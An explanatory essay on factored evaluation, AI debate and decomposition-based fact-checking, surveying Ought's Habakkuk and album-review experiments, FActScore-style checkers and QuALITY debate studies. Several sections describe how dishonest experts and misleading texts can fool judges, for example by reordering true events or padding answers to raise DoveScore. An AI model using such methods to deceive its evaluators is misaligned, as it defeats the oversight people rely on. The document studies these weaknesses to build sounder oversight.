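# Which kinds of questions factored evaluation works for

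## What factored evaluation is and which questions it was meant to reach

Factored evaluation is a way of judging answers to questions that are too hard for the judge to settle directly. The judge asks smaller questions about the answer, and other people judge the answers to those questions in the same way, until each remaining question is simple enough for someone to settle directly. The research group Ought began running experiments on the method in March 2019, with people in every role. It hoped that AI systems would eventually take over those roles and help with questions that have no answer key, such as which policies would curb climate change, which career to pursue, or whether to have laser eye surgery.

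### Experts who care only about their score

Ought started from a problem of delegation. Someone has a hard question and can reach experts, human or machine, who know enough to answer it. These experts care about the score the asker gives their answers, not about the asker. The score could be a payment or, for a machine learning system, the reward signal in training. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a June 2019 talk, is about how to set up the scoring so that these experts are as helpful as experts who do care about the asker.

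Some tasks have results that are easy to evaluate. Counting the territory shows who won a game of Go, and checking whether Bob paid shows whether a salesman persuaded him to buy a book. Ought called these tasks closed. Designing a great board game or finding a book that will actually help Bob is open-ended, because a large part of the work is figuring out what success means. The asker cannot rely on waiting for results, which may take years to arrive and may be hard to interpret. The asker also cannot check the expert's reasoning, because they hired the expert for knowing more than they do.

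Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, deliberately took a harsh view of experts in his talk, assuming that they only seek high scores. He expected that a working system would have to assume more about them, but he thought this was a good place to start because a mechanism that needs few assumptions would cover many kinds of expert.

The problem looked tractable to him because some questions are easy to judge even for someone who knows little about the subject. A person who cannot rank two pieces of medical advice can still read a clinical trial and tell which of two summaries of it is faithful. Factored evaluation tries to use easy questions like this one to settle harder ones. A judge receives a question and two competing answers, and picks the better one if the difference is clear. If it isn't, the judge asks subquestions, the experts supply competing answers to each, and a fresh judge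 chooses between them by the same procedure. The first judge then uses the winning subanswers to choose between the original two. Experts are rewarded according to these choices, so at every level they have a reason to give answers that will hold up under questioning.

### From splitting the task to splitting the judging

Before factored evaluation, Ought experimented through 2018 with factored generation, in which participants split the task itself, hand the pieces on and build an answer from what comes back. Ought illustrated the difference with a grammar exercise. In factored generation, a participant has to list all the nouns in a sentence, while in factored evaluation the participant only has to choose the better of two answers, "dog" and "cat", proposed by two other people.

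The generation experiments were slow. Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people, and all but one used reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few of those they tried. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, it found that splitting up thought seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, but it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the central difficulty. To save time, it introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions from which the researchers expected to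 learn least.

By March 2019 Ought had switched to evaluation, for four reasons. The simplest is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Verifying a finished Sudoku, for example, takes much less work than solving it. Ought also saw no point in rebuilding, piece by piece, abilities that experts already have. If a machine learning system gives good answers when trained as a whole, people can use it as it is and work on telling its good answers from its bad ones.

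Factored generation also took a lot of work, because any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subquestions. Oracles could answer the questions in the less interesting branches, but somebody then had to decide which branches to expand. If that person is an adversary who wins by finding a branch where the decomposition fails, the set-up is already close to factored evaluation. The remaining reason to prefer factored evaluation is that factored generation gives a learning system only a demonstration to copy. A system that cannot copy it exactly also needs to know which imperfect attempts are better than others, and factored evaluation provides that ranking.

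The Sudoku argument probably matters most of these, but it is also the least certain to hold outside puzzles. Anyone can check a Sudoku solution by applying a short set of rules, but it is not obvious that a career plan is easier to check than to write. The complaint about size also remained, because within months Ought found that the trees grew large in factored evaluation too.

Ought expected deployed systems to combine the two approaches, and it later returned to splitting the task. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described a way to improve language-model programs that answer science questions, in which a person finds the component that fails and breaks it down further. Success with this method is evidence about producing answers in pieces, but it leaves open whether judges can tell good answers from bad ones in pieces, especially when one of the experts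 is trying to mislead them.

### Project Habakkuk, from the root question to two quotations

Project Habakkuk was a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. Ought created an artificial gap in knowledge by giving the Wikipedia article about the project to the experts but not to the judge. One expert was told to be as accurate and honest as possible. The other tried to trick the judge into accepting an answer that sounded plausible but that any reader of the article would see was wrong. In his talk, Stuhlmüller followed one line of questioning to its end.

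1. The root question is whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One answer is that it could have, if military commanders had not opposed it. The other is that it would have failed because of fundamental problems with the approach. To someone who has never heard of the project, both sound reasonable.
2. The judge therefore asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. The argument that comes back is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that it is possible to build a boat out of pykrete, which counts in favour of "could have worked".
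3. The judge asks how strong that argument is. This question goes to a new judge, who sees only the question and two answers to it: that the argument is strong, and that some claims refute it.
4. The new judge cannot settle this by looking, and splits it again. The opposing claim is that the *MythBusters* team did not think the idea would work at scale. Would that refute the argument, if true? And is it true?
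5. For the question of whether it is true, the two answers rest on different quotations from the article. In one, the team concludes that pykrete is bulletproof, among other things. In the other, the team has built a small boat but doubts that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The quotation about the doubts is clearly the better answer, and a judge can see this knowing nothing about Habakkuk.

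The verdicts then pass back up the tree. The claim is true and refutes the argument, so the argument is weak, and the original judge has one less reason to think the carrier could have worked. But if a better argument for that answer existed and nobody put it forward, refuting the *MythBusters* argument proves little. Factored evaluation addresses this by having the experts compete over the choice of argument as well, but a reader who follows only this branch has to trust that the best argument was chosen.

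The example also depends on two convenient conditions. Nobody can fake the quotations, a rule that Ought kept in its later experiments with album reviews, and the article determines which answer is right. The experiments also did not fully test the incentives. The dishonest expert had a reward for tricking the judge, but Stuhlmüller told an audience member that Ought was, for the time being, relying on the honest expert to do the right thing. The walk-through illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how well it works. In an update later in 2019, Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even on reading questions.

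### Two ways of making the questions harder

Reading questions were an easy starting point by design, and Ought planned to move away from them in two directions.

One plan was to widen the gap in knowledge between judge and expert. Experts who had read an article would be replaced by experts who had read whole books, then by experts with all of Google, and finally by people with deep expertise that no search could find, who were fluent in concepts the judge could not learn in a reasonable time. Stuhlmüller's example was a physicist answering someone who knows no physics.

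The other was to make the questions more subjective. The early ones had right and wrong answers, while later ones would be about what people ought to do, or would like to do, given their own preferences.

The two directions strain different parts of the method. With a single article, the tree usually ends in a quotation, whereas an argument in physics may end in a concept the judge does not know. A subjective question may rest on facts that can be checked, but turning them into a decision is difficult. The experimenters also have no reference answer to show whether the judge chose well.

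In 2019, Stuhlmüller told his audience that Ought wanted to understand which sorts of questions factored evaluation reliably works for, "if any", and hoped to have fairly conclusive evidence on limited sets of questions within a year or so.

### Debate and iterated amplification

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI were working on the same problem in late 2019. *Writeup* describes their work as a search for ways to let evaluators who aren't experts get correct and helpful answers from experts. They started from debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

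In a debate, two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The full case for any destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. If both sides argue well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can watch one game between two Go professionals and see which is likely to be the better player.

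Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question for any particular setting, but they could prove results for an idealised judge, an algorithm H whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question q. If one expert shows H a solution x and H checks it, the method can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", the class called NP. If a second expert may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the size of q, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

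Counting prime numbers illustrates this. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous limit, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and so on, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has only added, subtracted and made one small check. Irving and colleagues offered the proof as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and many considerations can't be combined as simply as adding numbers. Their one formal experiment used programs and images of handwritten digits, with no people or language involved. A program that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the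 time.

Iterated amplification is more closely related to factored evaluation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which a person H takes a question, thinks of subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI model X, and composes an answer from the replies. The team of H and these copies, written Amplify^H(X), should do slightly better than X alone. X then learns to produce the team's answers in a single step, H forms a new team with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. H never has to read all the material. For example, if asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, H could divide the question until each piece depended on a few isolated facts.

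The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program split up the problems instead of a person. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. But Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that this gave no evidence about whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks. Ought's experiments with people could help answer that question. Owain Evans, who worked on them, described their goal as learning whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. Ought regarded factored evaluation as effectively amplification with reinforcement learning. The team's judgement becomes a score and X learns to give answers that score well, whereas in the toy experiments it learned to imitate the team.

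Debate results are indirect evidence about factored evaluation because the judges see different amounts of the argument. A factored judge sees one step, while a debate judge usually sees the entire exchange before naming a winner, which Ought (2020) singled out as the main difference between the methods. A debate judge can therefore catch contradictions and use earlier turns to understand later ones. A factored judge can do neither, but seeing a single step also gives a smooth talker less opportunity to sway the judgment. Irving and colleagues considered a debate judge who could follow only three statements at a time out of a hundred. In theory such a judge loses nothing, just as an amateur can referee Go by checking each move against the rules and reading the final score. They suspected that real people would find this unnatural and might make more mistakes. Debate may therefore help on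 some kinds of question because the judge sees the whole exchange, and it may fail on others where judges who each see one step would have succeeded.

### Four things to ask of any kind of question

Whether factored evaluation has a chance on a given kind of question seems to depend on four things.

1. Can anyone check the smallest questions? The Habakkuk example ends in quotations that nobody can fake. Irving and colleagues set the same condition for debate: there is no use in arguing over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.
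2. Does each step make sense alone? The judge who compared the two quotations needed nothing else from the article. Other conclusions rest on the drift of several pages, and someone who sees one sentence of them may be worse off than someone who sees none.
3. How do the verdicts on the parts recombine into a verdict on the whole? Prime counts add up. For arguments, Ought later used a weakest-link rule, under which one bad step sinks the claim. Ten considerations for and against changing careers follow neither pattern, and weighing them may be as hard as the root question was.
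4. What counts as the right answer? For Habakkuk it is whatever the article supports. For a question of taste or values it may be the asker's own preferences, or the opinion of experts who disagree with each other, and then even a method that worked would be hard to recognise as working.

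## Checking the separate facts in a long answer

A short biography of a well-known person comes close to passing all four tests. Anyone can look up a date of birth, and the date makes sense without the rest of the text. A checker can count the true statements, and an encyclopaedia provides the ground truth. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that evaluate long answers from language models by splitting them into single claims and comparing each one with Wikipedia or search results.

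These programs resemble factored evaluation but are simpler. They split an answer only once, by a fixed procedure, and no expert argues for or against a claim. Their results are good evidence about whether a judge can settle small questions and whether the small verdicts add up to a sound verdict on the whole answer. These results are weaker evidence about factored evaluation with competing experts, because a rival expert could choose which claim to attack.

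### From a biography to a percentage

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version of this method. In one of its examples, a language model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in various television programmes, including *ASAP* (*All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party*), *Maalaala Mo Kaya* and an instalment of *Wansapanataym Presents*.

1. A language model cuts the sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. There are eight here, including that Garcia has appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a television show.
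2. "She" becomes "Ylona Garcia", so that each fact makes sense to a checker who has not read the sentence. FActScore had no separate stage for this rewriting, but most later systems do.
3. A search program retrieves passages from Garcia's Wikipedia page.
4. A person or a language model decides whether Wikipedia supports each fact. Four of the eight pass. The appearances in the second and third shows have no support. The last two facts say that those two titles are television shows, and the checkers marked them irrelevant, since they only matter if Garcia appeared in them.
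5. The score is the share of supported facts, which is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Irrelevant facts count against the answer.

An answer's score is the fraction of its facts that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average score over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count against it.

The formula depends on three assumptions: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because biographies roughly satisfy all three. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same assumptions.

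In the original study, freelancers checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems that are now long out of date. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Where two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. The study chose biographies for their clear facts, but some small questions still had no clear answer, and these caused most of the disagreements. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector some forty years before Fischer patented his.

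### How often the programs agree with people

Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the process. They reported that the automated estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

That figure describes averages. In one configuration, the program put ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure, but it was mediocre at picking out the individual unsupported facts. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 70.5 out of 100. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections had largely cancelled out. Another configuration did better on individual facts, at 80.2, but it accepted too many unsupported ones and overestimated the total at 65.1%. Errors that cancel out are acceptable for ranking systems over hundreds of biographies, but the resulting average doesn't help a judge whose verdict depends on the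 one false fact that a dishonest expert has slipped in.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single Wikipedia page with Google searches, by default five for each fact. It also adds steps that rewrite facts to stand alone and discard irrelevant ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore and SAFE with human checkers on 786 facts from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority of three checkers on 70.0% of the facts and SAFE on 84.5%. The paper's own system, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for what Wikipedia does not support, reached 89.3%. SAFE took almost half an hour and cost about $0.49 per answer, while BAFE took seven minutes and cost $0.07.

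The comparison is a little unfair to FActScore because these checkers could use the whole internet, whereas FActScore is only meant to measure support in Wikipedia. One fact in the test biographies was that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected it because the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention Hackford, although the film's own page does.

Using factored evaluation to choose between two answers is slightly different from using it to check one. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with pairs of long factual answers. Fact-checking tools improved language models' choices, and the resulting system agreed with the reference verdicts more often than human annotators did. However, changing only the instructions and how the verdict was read from the output raised GPT-4o's agreement from 63%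 to 78% without any tools. A gain from splitting answers into separate facts therefore means little unless the judge that read them whole also had good instructions.

Questions outside biography are harder. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues collected eleven language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Professional annotators then looked for evidence in web pages from a fixed list of accountable sources. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were given a claim and the relevant passage from the page that settled it, and had to judge whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Even with the evidence already found for them, they gave the right verdict only about 74% to 75% of the time.

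One result favours the basic idea of factored evaluation. All four small open models in the test did much worse when given the original question and full answer along with the claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, accepted 54% of claims when given each one with its evidence, but 93% when the question and answer were added. The models' instructions were to judge only the claim, but they seem to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence for it. The performance of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 fell much less. Showing a judge one claim at a time may therefore help weak judges more than strong ones.

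### When splitting helps

Splitting should help most when a sentence mixes true and false parts. Suppose a sentence makes three assertions, and the evidence strongly supports two but contradicts the third. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a program for splitting claims, describes how a model judging the whole sentence can accept it because the support for the two outweighs the contradiction of the third. Checking the third assertion alone exposes the error.

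Checking the parts separately helps only if the rule for recombining the verdicts rejects the whole sentence when any one part is refuted. *CREDENCE* describes its rule this way in one place but as a majority vote in another. Under a majority vote, a sentence with two true parts and one false part would still be accepted. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a related error in its own splitting program, which sometimes left a complex statement whole and then accepted it on partial evidence.

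In practice the gains have been inconsistent. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) noted that some studies reported improvements from splitting and others declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested a strict rule under which a claim passes only if a document supports every part of it. GPT-4's performance barely changed, but checking cost two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims made the verdicts worse, mainly because some subquestions were about side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the disputed figure.

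Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer a plausible explanation for the mixed record. They took 399 complex claims that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 parts. For each part, annotators marked the sentences in news reports that settled it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims under several conditions, with these average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

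| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The undivided claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each part | 0.587 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| The parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
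| The parts with the model's own verdicts, and all the evidence repeated | 0.434 |

Splitting a claim into parts clearly helped only when each part came with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The score of 0.627 in that setting is an upper limit, because people chose the evidence and supplied the correct verdicts. Repeating all the evidence for every part did not significantly raise F1 even with correct verdicts, and with the model's own verdicts it did far worse than not splitting. On another collection of claims, which had no evidence matched to the parts, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

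The kind of error also mattered. A second program was much worse than Qwen3-14B at judging the parts, but it answered "unverified" more than twice as often. When its verdicts replaced Qwen's, the score on the whole claims was nearly as high, at 0.584, though it varied widely between runs. Marking a part "unverified" probably harms the verdict on the whole claim less than a confident mistake does.

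Factored evaluation is often designed to give the judge the deciding passage. In the Habakkuk example, each answer about the *MythBusters* team came with its own quotation, so the judge didn't have to search the article. Niwa and colleagues' results also suggest how much this helps a weak judge. When given the deciding passage, the six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on a similar F1 measure. When they had to find it among as many as ten web pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. But the annotators in these studies were trying to find the right evidence, which a dishonest expert would not do.

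### A forecast without its condition

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a claim that changed when a program extracted it. An answer about gold stated that the price could fall by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The program, SAFE, extracted the fall in price but dropped the condition. A checker who then looks for evidence that the price could fall by that much is checking a claim the answer never made, so the verdict doesn't show whether the answer was right.

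Four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers to everyday questions and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete facts, about half had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous term, and 6% made a comparison without naming one of the things compared.

These faults tend to make an answer look more accurate than it is. Liu and colleagues picked a second set of answers because such faults were frequent in them, and annotators restored the missing context by hand. The verdict then changed for 24.9% of the repaired facts, with fewer supported and more contradicted.

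The obvious remedy is to rewrite each claim with its context. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, found that this also improves the search for evidence. But restoring all the context would reproduce the original text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a sensible limit, which is to add missing context only if it would change the verdict. In a claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount, only one court fits, so naming it would not change the verdict, whereas adding the condition about jewellery would. The same test would suit the steps of factored evaluation, where a quotation can lose its meaning in the same way, but someone has to see the context to apply it.

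Splitting an answer into smaller claims creates more places where context can be lost, and there is no natural size at which to stop. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed rules may struggle when some sentences contain far more facts than others. The size of the claims also affects the score. Garcia's single appearance in *ASAP* added three supported facts to her biography's score, because the program also counted what the letters stand for and the fact that *ASAP* is a television show.

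Splitting does little damage to some texts. *VetScore* (2026) checks long answers to veterinary questions. Its developers examined 120 splits by hand and found faults in 11, mostly slight shifts of meaning. Correcting them changed the score by 0.07 on average in the affected cases, and by 0.006 over all 120. The effect on the average is small, but a faulty piece could still mislead a judge who had to rely on it.

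Before checking starts, VERIFACT uses three language models to flag facts that seem incomplete and a model to rewrite them. On the difficult answers, VERIFACT left 22.5% of facts incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE. GPT-4o counted the incomplete facts and was also one of the three models that flagged them, which could have favoured VERIFACT. A version that used only the other two models still reached 26.3%, so the improvement is probably real.

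### Claims that no source settles

Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims. The sources supported 48.6% of them and refuted 13.1%. Annotators could not settle another 29.2%, and the remaining 9.1% were opinions or other statements that are neither true nor false. All but two of the claims had at least one page to consult, so missing search results can't explain the unsettled ones.

Some false facts are hard to catch because no source directly contradicts them. PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. No sentence in Wikipedia contradicts this, so a checker has to read the pages about Faye and the film and notice that neither mentions the other. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by the automatic checker that was best at individual facts, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact.

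The score also depends heavily on how the recombination rule treats unsettled claims, even when the individual verdicts stay the same. If unsettled claims count against the answers, as in FActScore, the Japanese answers score 929 out of 1,738, or 53%. If only settled claims count, they score 929 out of 1,179, or 79%.

Human annotators also cannot always reach a judgement. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) compared human judgements with VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that tries to extract only verifiable claims. Agreement was substantial, but the calculation excluded 25 of the 120 human judgements because the annotator could not decide.

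Factored evaluation needs a rule about who has to prove what, though it does not need a percentage. Suppose the honest expert says Faye was not in the film and the dishonest one says she was. If neither can prove it, then without such a rule the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

### How a high average can approve a bad answer

An answer's overall score can be misleading even when every claim in it has been checked correctly. The simplest reason is that claims differ in importance. For example, someone asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and the answer begins by wrongly saying that there is normally a fee. If the other ten claims are correct, including the number to dial, the answer scores 10 out of 11, or 91%, even though it misled the person about what they asked.

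In the Japanese data, only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. All six models were less accurate at checking these central claims than the supplementary ones, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but GPT-5.1 was more accurate on central claims (70.7% versus 67.0%), so choosing a checker by overall accuracy would have meant choosing a weaker one for the claims that matter most.

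An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England in which every statement could pass a fact check. The biography says how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-70B why English was not the official language of the United States, it answered that the country had no federal official language but gave no reasons. All the facts in the answer were correct, but they covered only 33.7% of the facts in a reference set compiled from other answers.

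Averaging the scores of separate facts can favor short answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, about 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. A judge who compared these averages would choose the short biography, even if the reader needed the many additional true facts in the long one.

Weights and reference lists can correct for both problems, but someone must first decide what is central to the question and what a complete answer contains. Those decisions are about the whole answer, and splitting it into separate facts does not settle them.

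### True facts in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) includes a test story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the text describes her going out with John before it describes the violence, each statement is still true, but the reader concludes that Amy's behaviour provoked Mike. Min and colleagues had warned that FActScore might not suit texts with deliberate or implicit deception, and it fails on texts like this one.

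Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 long texts, either television transcripts or passages from books, each with a correct summary. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, listed the events in the summary, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new account one event at a time, under instructions to present each event as happening after the last. The share of event pairs in the wrong order was 80% to 90% at the easiest of the four difficulty levels and 5% to 15% at the hardest. Annotators checked 200 of the accounts and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning of the story.

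The results below give the chance that a checker scores a correct summary above a misleading one, averaged over the four levels. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | How it reads the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One fact at a time | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | All at once | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | One fact at a time, then the order of events | 65.3% |

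FActScore, running on GPT-4o-mini, did no better than guessing. The same model scored nearly 14 percentage points higher when it gave a holistic judgement instead of checking facts separately. AlignScore splits text into larger pieces and kept slightly more of the story. The holistic judgement was not good either, but the test included only small and medium-sized models, and stronger ones might do better.

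DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' repair. It separates events from descriptive facts such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. It checks each one against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts. Its formula is

α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the proportion of all facts that are events. O is the order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

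If an account describes five true events but reverses three of the ten pairs they form, FActScore would still give it 100%. DoveScore improves on this by giving it 0.7, because O is 0.7 and there are no descriptive facts. But if the writer adds five true and harmless descriptions, α falls to one half and the score rises to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, even though the account is just as misleading. Padding can raise the score because DoveScore averages the order score with the score for descriptive facts.

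The measured gain is also modest. DoveScore finished one percentage point ahead of GPT-4o-mini's holistic judgement. At the hardest level it scored 57.9%, while the model Qwen3-32B scored 59.2% by reading everything at once. The hardest level matters most because someone who wants to mislead would move only one or two events.

VERIFACT instead turns relations into claims. If an answer says that one thing happened because of another or after it, and none of the extracted facts records this, the program adds a fact that does. On the difficult answers, this reduced missing relations from 1.22 per answer to 0.76. The method looks for relations in the answer's wording, including words such as "making" that link a cause to its effect. Readers of the story about Amy need no such word, because they infer the cause from the order of the sentences.

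A rival expert could state the false implication as an explicit claim that the outing came before the violence. A judge could then settle that claim with two quotations from the source, without averaging anything. None of these experiments included a rival expert, so they don't show how often one would spot the implication or how often a judge would see why it matters.

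## Questions about a text the judge has not read

Unlike the fact-checking programs, experiments with hidden texts use rival experts. Two experts read a document and argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who has not read the document chooses between them. The experimenters can read it too, so they know which answer is right. Ought tested factored evaluation this way in 2019, using reviews of music albums. Later researchers used the same artificial gap in knowledge to test debate, mostly on a single collection of reading questions, and most found that debate helped. Like other debate results, these are only indirect evidence about factored evaluation.

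### Album reviews, 650 characters at a time

The reviews came from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 100 words, and so could never read a whole review. As in the Habakkuk example, one expert was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge. Before deciding, the judge could ask up to six questions, each of which went to a different judge who followed the same rules. Nobody could lie about what a quotation said or where it appeared in the review.

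Ought had no reliable success to report and published no success rate, but its 2019 update described what had gone wrong in practice.

One disappointment was that good strategies did not emerge by themselves. Ought had set up the experiment as a game and expected participants to discover which questions to ask as they tried to win. They did find some interesting tactics, but many of these depended on the particular rules or on the text being a music review. Ought collected four more general ideas:

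- Split each answer into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each.
- Ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, and which parts of it are likely to mislead.
- Ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then follow it.
- Ask for a complete, structured argument for each answer at the start, and check the two arguments.

Ought thought that none of these was enough on its own. For example, asking for a procedure moves the difficulty to another question, because the malicious expert can propose a procedure too. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, would have to focus on designing strategies.

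Participants, even skilled ones, also made avoidable mistakes, which add up in a tree. If a verdict depends on ten judgements, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. Ought's remedy was to give the same question to several people and let them vote. With three voters on each question, the chance that all ten are right rises to 75%. But voting removes only accidental slips, because a misleading answer that would fool most people will probably win the vote too.

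The size of the trees was the most serious obstacle. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the root question. Nobody can tell from an unfinished tree whether the judge would have chosen well. Ought therefore introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore a single path and each defers to the other's answers elsewhere. It also planned to have its own staff write the strategies and to start again with trees only one layer deep.

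Despite these problems, the judges may have had the information they needed. The experiment mostly failed to produce enough finished trees, played with good enough strategies, to tell.

### A negative result on QuALITY

Debate is much easier to test because it doesn't need a tree of separate judges. Most of the debate experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. On its hardest questions, most people chose a wrong answer after 45 seconds with the passage, while people with unlimited time chose the right one. The debates usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

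Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, found no benefit from debate. Writers had written an argument for each answer, supported by snippets from the passage, and freelancers then wrote a rebuttal of each argument. The sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could consult the passage. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the snippets to help them and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals as well, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with a single round of arguments had also found mostly no effect.

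One example shows how a wrong answer can be defended with an accurate quotation. In the story, an alien ship is carrying a group of humans, and the question asks for the ship's main concern. The right answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer relies on the ship's plea that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged, and on the claim that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The conclusion doesn't follow. The rebuttal is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No single quotation can prove that, but the rebuttal also includes a passage in which the ship explains that its masters want to question and examine the humans.

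### Student debaters and language models

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reported the first clearly positive result, using a stricter version of the test. The judges never saw the story. The debaters, mostly members of the New York University debate team, could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story. Readers had marked the questions as needing more than a sentence or two of context.

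Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). The highest achievable score was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters considered 10% of the official answers arguable and another 3% wrong. The researchers added consultancy partway through the study and the participants changed over the months, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

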